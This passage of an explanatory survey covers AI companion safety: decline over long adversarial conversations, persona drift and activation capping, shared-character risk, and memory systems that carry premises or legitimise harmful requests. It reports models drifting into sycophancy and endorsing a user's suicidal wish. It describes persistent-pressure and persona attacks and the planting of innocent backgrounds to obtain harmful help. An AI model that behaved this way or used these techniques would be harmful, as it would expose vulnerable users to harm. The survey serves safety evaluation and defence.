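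Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested persistent pressure over much longer conversations. A second copy of the model under test played a user with a fixed harmful goal, either specialized medical advice or information about building weapons, and kept pursuing it whatever the assistant wrote. An automatic classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The researchers measure depth in messages, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the fifty-first.

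| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

For the sixth reply, the researchers gave each side two possible responses at each step and followed every resulting branch. They repeated this with ten random seeds. For the fifty-first reply, they sampled 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and request.

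The share of safe replies falls by 39 to 57 percentage points over the first five follow-ups, but by only 16 to 23 points over the next 45. An evaluation that stops at six turns would therefore measure most of the decline, at least under pressure this direct.

The table gives per-turn rates that include replies from conversations that had already failed, so it does not show how the hazard changed. Between 56% and 85% of the fifty-first replies were unsafe, so at least that share of conversations contained an unsafe reply. The true share is probably higher, because some conversations will have failed earlier and recovered.

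Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the simulated user's messages. In the conversation they plot, the user's messages grew less overtly harmful over time while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. This suggests the assistant was responding to the accumulated history and not just the latest message. But the researchers acknowledge that a harmless-looking follow-up ("and the next step?") can serve the same goal as an explicit request.

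They call the work a proof of concept, which seems right. The models have between 3 and 26 billion parameters, small by current standards, and the study used only two opening requests. No person checked the classifier's labels, and real users rarely pursue one forbidden goal for 51 turns. The same model also played both sides, so some of the late decline could come from a model conversing with itself. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates between copies of one model and found that each model settled into its own pattern, largely regardless of topic.

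A better way to separate history from pressure is to hold the final message fixed and vary what comes before it. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did this in *DelusionEval*, using the chat logs of 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm. They cut the logs into windows of up to 20 messages and asked each model to answer every user message in a window. The model's input was always the original transcript, without its own earlier test answers. When they added 350 older messages from the same chat (about 175 turns) before the window, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when the user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

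Other behaviour changed less. Each extra 100 messages raised the rate of romantic and other relationship-building replies by about 6 percentage points and the rate of delusional replies by about 4. It lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points and had no clear effect on flattery or helping with harm. These estimates account for how often the same behaviour appeared in earlier replies, so imitation of those replies doesn't fully explain the changes.

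The histories come from a few people who had already come to harm, and GPT-4o wrote most of the replies in them, so the tested models were continuing another model's conversation. Only windows late in a long chat have 350 earlier messages to add, so the two self-harm rates may partly reflect different moments in people's lives. The judge, another language model, matched human labels about 78% of the time. This is still the most relevant evidence on conversation length for people in crisis, because the user messages came from real people.

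Long conversations may change a model's behaviour partly because unchallenged premises accumulate. If a user mentions a secret message in the news at turn 3 and the model doesn't question it, it is part of the shared background by turn 10. In a 12-turn pilot, Liu, Zheng and colleagues gave models periodic reminders that brought the conversation back to what was known (*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*). The reminders lowered endorsement of unsupported beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4. A single safety instruction at the start worked about as well, but the pilot had only nine simulated users and could easily have missed a difference.

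### Moving away from the assistant character

A language model first learns to predict all sorts of text, so it can write as a pirate or a prophet as readily as a helpful adviser. Later training makes the helpful adviser the default. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines how firmly that default holds by studying the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text.

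They began with 275 roles, from gamer to oracle. For each role they wrote five instructions and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. A language model acting as judge discarded answers that did not play the part. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one vector per role, and did the same for the model answering as itself. The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between the two averages:

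v = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean of the role vectors).

The position of a reply along v then measures how assistant-like the model's internal state is. The researchers found a similar direction when they looked for the main way in which the roles differed from one another, without using the default assistant, so the direction isn't an artefact of the subtraction. Evaluators and consultants were near one end, and bards and ghosts were near the other.

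The researchers simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on four subjects, with three different models playing the user, to see what moves a model along the axis. Coding and writing help kept the tested models close to the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI moved them far from it, although nobody was trying to break their safeguards. In the messages with the strongest effect, the user disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed the model to describe its inner experience or asked it to write in a particular voice.

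The position depended mostly on the latest message. A statistical model that saw only the text of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply landed, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. So a model has little momentum along the axis, and in companion-style chats the user's next message keeps supplying the push. (The user's next message is itself partly a response to the model's last one, so the two can still lead each other astray.)

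Ordinary requests can therefore bring a model back to the assistant range. In one case study, Qwen 3 32B played a broker of inside information and answered a series of unethical questions. After the user asked for several plain explanations, the model returned to that range and refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns.

The subjects that cause drift also come up in general-purpose chatbots, not only in companion products. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that many users of general-purpose chatbots turn to them for social and emotional support within a few days, often without meaning to. An assistant tested on homework and code may later be used much of the time for the kind of conversation in which it drifts furthest.

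A model that has drifted is more likely to give harmful answers, but it doesn't always do so. Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening turns that left the model at different points on the axis, then followed each with 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end, and their rate correlated moderately with distance from it (r between 0.39 and 0.52). Distance therefore leaves most of the variation unexplained, and some of that variation depends on which character the model has moved towards. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

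Missing a sign of suicidal intent is very different from complying with a request for help with ransomware, and the study examines such missed signs through case studies. In one, Llama 3.3 70B responded cautiously at first to a simulated user who was growing attached to it, but it drifted steadily and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

The researchers then tried to hold the models in place with *activation capping*. At each step of writing a reply, they measured the activation h along the axis and, if it fell below a threshold τ, raised it to τ:

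h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis, with v scaled to length 1. If τ is 5, the correction leaves a position of 7 unchanged and moves a position of 2 by 3 units in the assistant direction. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60% when τ was set near the position of a typical assistant reply and the correction was applied at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence did not fall.

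That result is for deliberate attacks that tell the model to play a harmful persona. Without capping, these attacks succeeded 65–89% of the time across the tested models, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working. The only evidence that capping prevents gradual drift comes from replays of single conversations, including the one with Llama, in which the user's messages stayed the same. In those replays, the capped models recognised distress and suggested contact with other people. All the tested models were open, non-frontier models with 27 to 70 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning.

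### How a companion's persona shifts the starting point

A companion's persona has several layers. Training gives the model a default assistant persona and the ability to play other characters. The operator or the user then writes a description of a different character, often called a *character card*. In CompanionEval, the card gives the companion's name, identity, relationship to the user and way of speaking. The software places the card before the conversation, so it shapes every reply, including the first. Many products also add a stored history of events in the relationship.

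A lasting persona starts the conversation some way from the default assistant. In the Gemma 2 27B model that Lu and colleagues studied, "romantic" was one of the five roles furthest from the assistant end of the main direction. A companion that plays a devoted partner may therefore start roughly where a general assistant ends up after a long emotional conversation. A kind, sensible character can still be safe, as the comparison of angels and demons suggests, but it won't necessarily have the default assistant's habits.

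In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight fictional characters to play, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and held conversations of more than 100 turns. At ten points in each conversation, they inserted test questions into copies of it. At the start, models with a persona complied with harmful requests more often than the same models without one, and also refused more harmless requests.

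As the conversations went on, the characters faded, the wording of the replies came to resemble the plain assistant's, and refusals of harmful requests rose towards the plain assistant's level. Salmani and Lewis found the opposite over a similar length.

The two results are compatible if the effect of length depends on where the persona starts and what the user keeps asking for. The users in *Persistent Personas?* put no pressure on the model. They asked about its favourite book, or for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a trip to Lyon, and practical requests like the last two keep a model near the assistant end of the axis. A model that starts as a vampire drifts towards the assistant when users ask it for recipes, while one that starts as an assistant drifts away when users make persistent demands or confess despair.

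Real companion use is probably closer to the second case. The characters lasted longer when the conversation was about them than when it was about tasks, and companion users mostly talk to the character as a character. Operators would also see fading as a defect, since people come back for a particular personality. An operator who makes the persona last may unintentionally preserve its less safe starting point too.

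Activation capping creates a similar tension, because it would keep a companion close to the assistant persona it is meant to depart from. The tension may be milder than it sounds, since in the inside-information case the capped Qwen still took on the role but redirected the user to lawful alternatives.

### One character, many users

Companion platforms can offer the same character to thousands of people. If the character's description contains a flaw, such as an instruction never to let the user leave upset, all of those users are exposed to it. Harmful replies are then *correlated* across users, which means that if one user gets a harmful reply, others with the same character are more likely to get one too.

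Correlation doesn't change the average, but it greatly changes the spread. Suppose that a platform has a million users spread evenly over 1,000 characters, and that each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful reply in a given month. The expected number of affected users is 1,000. If failures are independent, the actual number will usually be within about 60 of that. Now suppose instead that each character has a 1% chance of being badly designed, that a bad one gives a harmful reply to 10% of its users, and that the others never fail. The expected number is still 1,000. The variance, however, is

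N × q(1 − q) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where N is the number of users, q the average risk, m the number of users per character and ρ the correlation between two users of the same character. Here ρ is about 0.1 and m is 1,000, so the variance is 100 times as large and the typical deviation from the average ten times as large. A month with 400 affected users or 1,600 would be unremarkable.

Shared characters also make failures easy to miss before launch. If ten of the 1,000 characters are bad, an evaluator who tests 50 at random has about a 60% chance of missing all of them. Once someone finds a bad character, though, repairing its description protects 1,000 people. An update to the underlying model can alter every character on the same day.

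These numbers are illustrative. CompanionEval can't provide real ones because it creates a separate character for each simulated user, so its results can't show whether failures come from a bad character or a difficult user. An operator could estimate ρ from its own logs by comparing failure rates between characters.

### Milder users and steadier models

Most of the steep curves come from tests in which the user is unusually insistent. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real ChatGPT users with language models asked to write the user's next message. After the assistant clearly disagreed with something the user had said, 20.5% of the real users who replied pushed back. Four of the five simulators pushed back more often, from 27.1% (GPT-6 Luna) to 50.0% (Claude Sonnet 5.5), while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so less often, at 13.5%. In a random sample that included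 milder disagreements, the rate for real users was 8–10%. Real users can also leave the conversation, which simulators rarely do.

Very long chats are uncommon as well. The 100-turn conversations in *Persistent Personas?* are longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large public collection of ChatGPT logs. A failure rate at turn 51 under constant pressure therefore describes a situation that the general public almost never encounters. But the people who come to harm may be concentrated among the few who have very long chats. The 18 users in *DelusionEval* contributed to a collection of 391,562 messages.

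Some recent models also do well in long conversations. In CompanionEval, whose simulated user presses hard, GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 5.1% of five-turn dialogues and 5.4% of seven-turn ones, and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in about 8% at both lengths, though both models had lower rates at one turn. On the histories in *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 produced delusional replies 15.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. But newer or larger models don't always do better. In the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave relationship-building replies about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) sorts models into four trajectories as a simulated user's delusions deepen, so no single curve of risk against conversation length applies to all of them.

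Simulated users can make a test too easy as well as too harsh. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated dialogues with 1,000 real ones about tasks. The simulated users caused less friction than real people, which can make a chatbot look better than it is.

Huang found that when simulating users, GPT-6 Luna objected mainly according to whether the assistant was factually right, while real users' objections depended more on whether it agreed with them. When the assistant endorsed a user's false claim, real users tended to accept the endorsement, but the simulator often disputed the claim it was supposed to hold. In one example about black holes, the real user restated the mistaken argument and the simulator corrected it. A simulated user with a delusion could likewise reject the delusion just as the model begins to agree, so the test would miss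 the mutual reinforcement it was meant to detect.

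## How memory carries risk from one conversation to the next

Closing a chat used to undo much of its drift, because the next one began with only the operator's instructions and none of the unchallenged premises and half-answers that had built up. Memory now carries some of that material into each new chat, usually as a short note without the conversation behind it, so the model can't determine whether the user was joking, guessing or in crisis.

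### From a remark to a line in the model's input

A memory system writes a note, stores it, retrieves it later and places it in the model's *context*, the text the model works from. For example, a user might type at 2 a.m., after an argument, "my sister has turned the whole family against me".

The software, often with help from a language model, selects what to keep. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that some products do this after each turn and others at the end of a session. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes two methods. The original saved memories, launched in April 2024, were notes that ChatGPT wrote during a chat in response to strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn on past chats, and the version released in mid-2026 builds on that process.

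Users seldom asked ChatGPT to save the older notes. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, audited 7,051 memory entries from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who had donated their histories. Only 4.64% of the entries followed a message that asked ChatGPT to remember something. The researchers detected such requests mainly by keyword and may have missed some, but hardly enough to make them common.

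A note can easily omit the circumstances of the remark it records. "User's sister has turned the family against them" leaves out the hour, the argument and the fact that this was one person's view. Zaman and Hoque give examples of passing symptoms that ChatGPT recorded as lasting conditions. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, measured the problem in two personal agents, which are programs that keep their own notes on a user. In 38.8% of runs the agent recorded the user's claim with more authority than the user had given it, and in 25.0% the note no longer showed where the claim came from.

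An assistant's memory can fail by keeping too much or too little. OpenAI writes that saved memories tended to go out of date, and that its new system revises "You're going to Singapore in July" once the trip is over. In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that compress their memory to fit on a device. Recall of a penicillin allergy scored 0.97 when every past turn was stored, but between 0.00 and 0.01 after compression. Losing the allergy is more dangerous than keeping an outdated travel plan, because the assistant could suggest penicillin to a user who asks what to take for a sinus infection.

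The simplest form of retrieval puts the whole list of notes before every conversation. Larger systems convert the user's message and each note into lists of numbers, q and m, and compare them by *cosine similarity*:

S(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖).

The system then passes on the few highest-scoring notes. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Similarity* that a note can be close to the message in subject and still be the wrong thing to rely on. For example, if the user asks how to word a wedding invitation to the sister, the 2 a.m. note will score highly.

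Finally, the software inserts the notes into the context, often among the operator's instructions, where they look like established background. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such memory "silently authoritative" and recommends separate controls on writing, retention, retrieval and deletion. The test assistant in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI mental health support, had some of these controls. It stored only facts that passed an allowlist, kept its memory below a size limit and marked retrieved notes as background so that the model wouldn't mistake them for a new message.

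The step that fails most often differs between systems. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, wrote histories in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as turning down sales pitches without asking. The user agrees in one version and just moves on in another. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should act alone only if the user agreed. The researchers traced each error to the step where the information about the user's agreement was lost or ignored.

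| Memory system | Lost in writing | Lost in retrieval | Available but not followed | Acted without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 28% | 35% | 20% | 17% |
| A-Mem | 5% | 55% | 20% | 20% |
| MemOS | 12% | 24% | 47% | 17% |
| LangMem | 46% | 0% | 31% | 23% |

Better recall wouldn't fix all of this. When the model was given the entire dialogue, 71% of its errors occurred even though the evidence was there.

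Chen and colleagues also examined what two complete personal agents had stored. When the agents kept a proposal that the user had not accepted, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86–100% of the time. The proposals in the study were about routine matters, but a companion could record its own bad advice in the same way. If it suggests cutting off the sister and the user changes the subject, the next conversation may begin with a note that the user has decided to cut her off.

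### More use, lasting premises and apparent legitimacy

Memory can raise a user's risk even if it doesn't change any replies, because people may talk more to a product that remembers them. As long as failures are rare, someone who goes from 10 turns a day to 15 has about 1.5 times the yearly risk.

There is little evidence that memory increases use. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, cites earlier work in which memory led people to disclose more to public-health chatbots. Disclosing more is different from talking for longer, though it probably raises the share of at-risk turns. An operator could measure the effect on use directly by switching memory on for a random half of new users and comparing how many turns each group takes.

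Memory can also carry a bad premise into later chats. The note about the user's sister may shape advice about a wedding, a loan or a lonely weekend months after the two have made up. Mao and colleagues give a milder example. A user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and promotes a keep-everything method called "Sentimental Archiving". In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, and the agent tells the client to catalogue every item.

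Notes about a user can do harm even when they are true, so correcting false notes would not remove this risk. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, describe an agent that remembers a user's hiking trips. It treats a harmful request about fire as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions, while the same model without memory refuses. They call this *intent legitimation*, because innocent personal facts lead the model to assume an innocent purpose.

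### Three hundred conversations with a stored premise

A small calculation shows how much the lifetime of a bad premise matters. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a user's memory is either *clean* or contains a harmful premise. A conversation includes a harmful reply with probability f₀ = 1 in 10,000 if the memory is clean and f₁ = 1 in 500 if it contains the premise. After each conversation with a clean memory, the software stores such a premise with probability a = 1 in 200. After each conversation with the premise in memory, the software or the user deletes it with probability d.

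Let cₙ be the probability that n conversations have passed without a harmful reply and that the memory is now clean. Let sₙ be the same with the premise stored. The user starts clean, so c₀ = 1 and s₀ = 0, and each conversation updates the pair:

cₙ₊₁ = cₙ(1 − f₀)(1 − a) + sₙ(1 − f₁)d

sₙ₊₁ = cₙ(1 − f₀)a + sₙ(1 − f₁)(1 − d)

The chance of at least one harmful reply in n conversations is 1 − cₙ − sₙ.

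| Memory policy (invented numbers) | Chance of a harmful reply in 300 conversations |
|---|---|
| No premise ever stored | 3.0% |
| Deletion after 1 in 10 conversations | 5.4% |
| Deletion after 1 in 100 conversations | 15.5% |
| No deletion | 24.8% |

Without deletion, the risk is about eight times as high as with a memory that stays clean. Storing a premise is rare in any one conversation, but over 300 conversations it happens to more than three-quarters of users, and the premise then affects every later chat. The risk per conversation rises from 1 in 10,000 at the start to about 1 in 690 by the 300th, although neither failure rate has changed. An evaluator who tested only new accounts would measure 1 in 10,000 and predict the 3.0% in the first row.

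Even slow deletion helps. If a premise has a 1 in 10 chance of being deleted in each conversation, it lasts ten conversations on average, and the share of conversations with a premise in memory settles at a/(a + d), or 4.8%. If the chance is 1 in 100, a premise lasts a hundred conversations on average, a third of the whole period.

The model leaves out a good deal. In practice, a premise may do more damage the more often the assistant repeats it, and a user who has absorbed it will bring it up again after the software deletes it. Real products also store many notes at once.

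### How often stored beliefs bend an answer

The ratio between f₁ and f₀ is invented, and it can't be checked directly because nobody has published the rate of dangerous replies with and without a given note in real use. Related benchmarks measure how often a stored belief changes an answer that should not depend on it.

PersistBench contains 200 tests of *sycophancy*, here meaning unwarranted agreement with the user's stored beliefs, and 200 of *leakage*, in which notes on one topic affect a reply about an unrelated one. Each test puts 4 to 16 notes before a single question. Another 100 tests check that the model uses notes when it should. A language model scores each reply from 1 to 5 for improper influence, and a score of 3 or more counts as a failure. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97.8% for sycophancy and 53% for leakage.

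Both figures depend on how Pulipaka and colleagues count failures. They draw three replies to each test and record a failure if any of the three fails. This suits a worst-case view, but it isn't a per-turn failure rate. If a model fails 53% of leakage tests under this rule, its failure rate per reply is between 18% and 53%. The low end applies if each failed test has only one bad reply, and the high end applies if all three are bad. For a sycophancy score of 97.8%, the range is 33% to 98%.

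The tests are also unusually hard. An automated search varied the notes and questions, favouring combinations that made three target models fail, and the researchers then checked the best candidates on three other models. People reviewed every test for realism. Pulipaka and colleagues consider the sycophancy tests close to the risk in real products, but the search selected these cases because models failed them, so even realistic ones may be uncommon.

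Two controls show that the notes contribute to the failures. When the researchers gave each leakage question the notes from a different test, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Removing the notes from the sycophancy tests also cut failures substantially.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same sycophancy tests on working memory systems, which had to store and retrieve the notes. Averaged over six models, the failure rate was 19.3% without memory. With memory, they report roughly 37.5–44.9%, depending on the system, though their published per-model results average 39.8–45.1%. Either way, memory about doubled the rate. These rates are well below PersistBench's, probably in part because the models and the judge were different and the systems passed only some of the notes to the models.

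The models varied widely around the average. The rate for Qwen-3-8B, a small model, rose from 30.5% without memory to between 76.5% and 90.0% with it. GPT-5.1's rate rose proportionally more, from 2.5% to about 8%, but stayed well below Qwen-3-8B's rate without memory.

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, examined where such errors arise. Their tests include factual questions whose answers a user's memory might distort, conflicts between memory and evidence, and preferences that have since changed. In three of the systems they examined, 61–62% of errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory, which means the model had the information but used it badly.

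Outdated notes are especially hard to handle. Using Qwen3-8B, A-Mem retrieved both the old and the updated preference in 98.57% of cases, but the answer was right in only 24.06% of those. Mem0 was right in 53.06% of cases when it retrieved only the update and 26.38% when it retrieved both. A product may therefore gain little by adding "the user has reconciled with their sister" without removing the earlier note.

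Xiang and colleagues also tried two simple fixes on another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Telling the model to be cautious with memory helped when memory conflicted with evidence, but made it worse at using valid preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average performance with all four memory set-ups tested.

Filtering memories at retrieval involves a similar trade-off. In PersistBench, raising the similarity threshold from 0% to 60% cut average sycophancy failures from 88% to 14% and leakage from 50% to zero, but it raised failures on the tests where memory should help from 20% to 97%. At that threshold, the filter had nearly disabled memory. GPT-4o had the same trade-off without a filter, with one of the lowest leakage rates (13%) but a 53% failure rate on the tests that required it to use a note.

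Zhang and colleagues got a better balance by training a small filter, MemGate, on pairs of suitable and unsuitable notes. With GPT-4o-mini in the personal agent OpenClaw, leakage fell from 27.0% to 3.5%, and the score on a general memory test rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8. This suggests a filter needs to judge whether a note suits the task as well as whether it is on the same subject.

Most of these tests concern facts, opinions and everyday advice. They don't measure how a stored belief affects a reply to someone in crisis.

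### True facts that weaken refusals

PS-Bench, which Guo and colleagues built to measure intent legitimation, tests for dangerous replies more directly. They gave memory systems the ordinary chat histories of ten fictional users, covering routines, hobbies, work and plans, and then sent harmful requests from existing safety tests in eight categories, including self-harm. Each system retrieved three notes per request. For comparison, they also ran each model with the same instructions but no information about the user. An automatic classifier classified each reply by whether it gave harmful help.

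The share of requests that got harmful help rose in all 25 combinations of five models and five memory systems. The relative increases ranged from 15.8% to 243.7%. The smallest was from 23.13% to 26.79% of requests, for GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, and the largest was from 9.00% to 30.93%, for DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent.

For self-harm requests, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful help 1.0% of the time without memory and between 20.4% and 39.8% with it. GPT-4o's rate rose from 5.0% to between 11.0% and 17.2%. Both increases occurred with histories that contained no false or planted information.

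Memory systems that keep detailed records of particular events usually produced a larger rise in risk than Mem0, which stores short general facts. Mem0 produced the smallest rise for four of the five models. The exception was GPT-4o, which had its smallest rise with A-Mem, one of the detailed systems. The systems also differ in how they organize and search their notes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail.

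The subject of the notes mattered too. Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations on one of five themes, including depression, loneliness and shortage of money. Harmful help increased mainly for request categories that matched the theme, and stayed level or fell for others. This is worrying because a user's history of depression should make a model more careful with a request about self-harm.

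Newer models than those tested in PS-Bench have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the test in which a user deliberately plants an innocent-looking background, such as a hobby or a research project, before making a related harmful request. Neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor GPT-5.1 gave harmful help without memory, but with it Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 17.5–22.0% of requests and GPT-5.1 for 11.2–14.0%.

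### Repairing the note

Products increasingly let users change or delete a stored note that causes harm. ChatGPT now shows which stored information it used to personalize an answer, and people can edit or delete it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. This works for a wrong address but much less well for a delusion, because the person who could delete the note believes it.

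Mao and colleagues tested several repairs. Their benchmark, PASB, has 1,600 tasks, which they ran with 16 models in two personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, the user makes a claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then wipe the conversation, leaving only the notes the agent chose to write, and ask three neutral questions in a new chat. A judge scores the answers on four measures of reliance on the claim. For each measure, a run fails if any of the three answers reaches the threshold, and the reported failure rate is the average across the four measures.

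That rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. The agents chose what to save, so some of the gap could come from saved claims being more persuasive, or from the models that saved them being easier to mislead. But the rate was still 28.4 percentage points higher with a saved claim when the researchers compared runs of the same task, and 25.3 points higher when they compared runs of the same model in the same agent. The newest models failed less often, at 16.8% without a saved claim and 40.8% with one, but the proportional effect of saving was larger for them than for older models.

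The researchers tried their repairs on one model, MiniMax-M3. The table gives failure rates over all runs when the later questions stayed on the same subject.

| Repair | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| User takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Agent treats all notes as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

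Changing the note works better than retracting the claim in conversation. The improvements look small because MiniMax-M3 saved the claim in less than a quarter of runs, and changing a note can't help in the rest. Over all tasks, asking for an edit in two turns brought the failure rate slightly below that of runs in which the agent had saved nothing.

In that sense editing repairs the damage, but it often leaves the saved claims in place. About three-quarters of them were still somewhere in the notes after two requests. Perhaps the agents reworded them or added the correction beside them, and that was enough for three questions in the next chat. It is unknown whether that would be enough after fifty chats, and the results on competing old and new memories give some reason for doubt.

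Preventing the note worked about as well as repairing it. A strong instruction not to save such claims cut the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8% to 14.2% in Hermes-Agent and from 23.6% to 13.9% in OpenClaw. The failure rate fell from 35.3% to 29.3% in Hermes-Agent and from 36.5% to 29.9% in OpenClaw. A weak warning had a much smaller effect.

Prevention alone would probably help less over a longer period. In the invented two-state example, cutting the chance of storing a premise by two-fifths lowers the risk over 300 conversations from 24.8% to 18.5%. Leaving that chance unchanged but deleting premises after 1 in 10 conversations lowers the risk to 5.4%. An instruction that lets some premises through needs to be combined with deletion, because those premises otherwise stay in memory permanently.

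### When memory reveals danger

A lack of memory also creates risk, because a model can miss a warning sign that depends on an earlier conversation. Suppose a user writes on Monday that there is no point in going on, and on Thursday opens a new chat to ask for help finding a new home for a much-loved dog. The second request may be a warning sign, but a model without access to Monday's message would see only a need for practical advice.

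OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) introduced *safety summaries*, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and they are separate from ChatGPT's general memory and personalization. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time.

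OpenAI reports gains from internal tests that imitate high-risk situations. The measure is how often the model gave the intended safe response.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | improved by 39% | improved by 52% |
| Within one long conversation | improved by 50% | improved by 16% |

The post doesn't state whether these percentages are relative or absolute, and it gives no starting rates. If the model had responded safely in half of the suicide and self-harm tests across conversations, a relative gain of 39% would raise its rate of safe responses to 69.5%, while a gain of 39 percentage points would raise it to 89%.

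Even so, the figures imply that before the update, ChatGPT failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long single-conversation tests on suicide and self-harm. A rate of safe responses can't exceed 100%, so a 50% improvement must have started from at most 67% if it is relative, or 50% if it is absolute. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so these tests don't measure how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use.

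The gains also do not isolate the effect of the summaries, because the same update included new training to recognize warning signs and to use earlier context more carefully. Comparing the updated model with and without summaries would separate their effect from that of the training.

Safety notes can be wrong. OpenAI had the summaries evaluated more than 4,000 times, and they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a false note that someone is suicidal could make later replies guarded or intrusive for as long as the note lasts. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about everyday quality, but it doesn't show how a mistaken summary affects the person it describes.

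A rule that quickly deletes bad premises could also delete the only record of a suicidal crisis. The operator can avoid this by storing the two kinds of note separately. It can let unverified claims about the sister expire after a few conversations, and keep the record of what the user wrote on Monday under stricter rules about its accuracy, its use and how long it is kept.

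## Estimating rare failures and describing the tail

Suppose a tester runs n independent conversations with a companion, and the judge finds no harmful reply in any of them. The per-conversation failure rate F could still be above zero, because a model that rarely fails will often get through a short test by luck. It does so with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for F gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

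F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. This means that a model with a higher rate would get through n trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996.

| Failure rate to rule out | Conversations needed, with no failures |
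|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so with one harmful conversation in 3,000, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 630. A higher confidence level also raises the bound, to 4.6/n at 99% confidence for a test with no failures. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends choosing the confidence level this way in early medical trials.

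A clean test is even weaker evidence when it has to distinguish an acceptable model from one that is only slightly worse. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how much a clean result should shift the odds. If the unacceptable failure rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, 138 clean prompts double the odds that the model has the acceptable rate, and 458 raise them tenfold. Rarer harms require proportionally more prompts, so if the unacceptable rate is 1 in a million and the acceptable rate is half that, the tenfold shift takes about 4.6 million.

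Drug-safety specialists use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. Chatbot testers need to apply it to subgroups too. If only 60 of 3,000 conversations with no harmful replies involved a suicidal user, the upper bound on the failure rate for suicidal users is 3/60, or 5%, and the other 2,940 conversations don't lower it.

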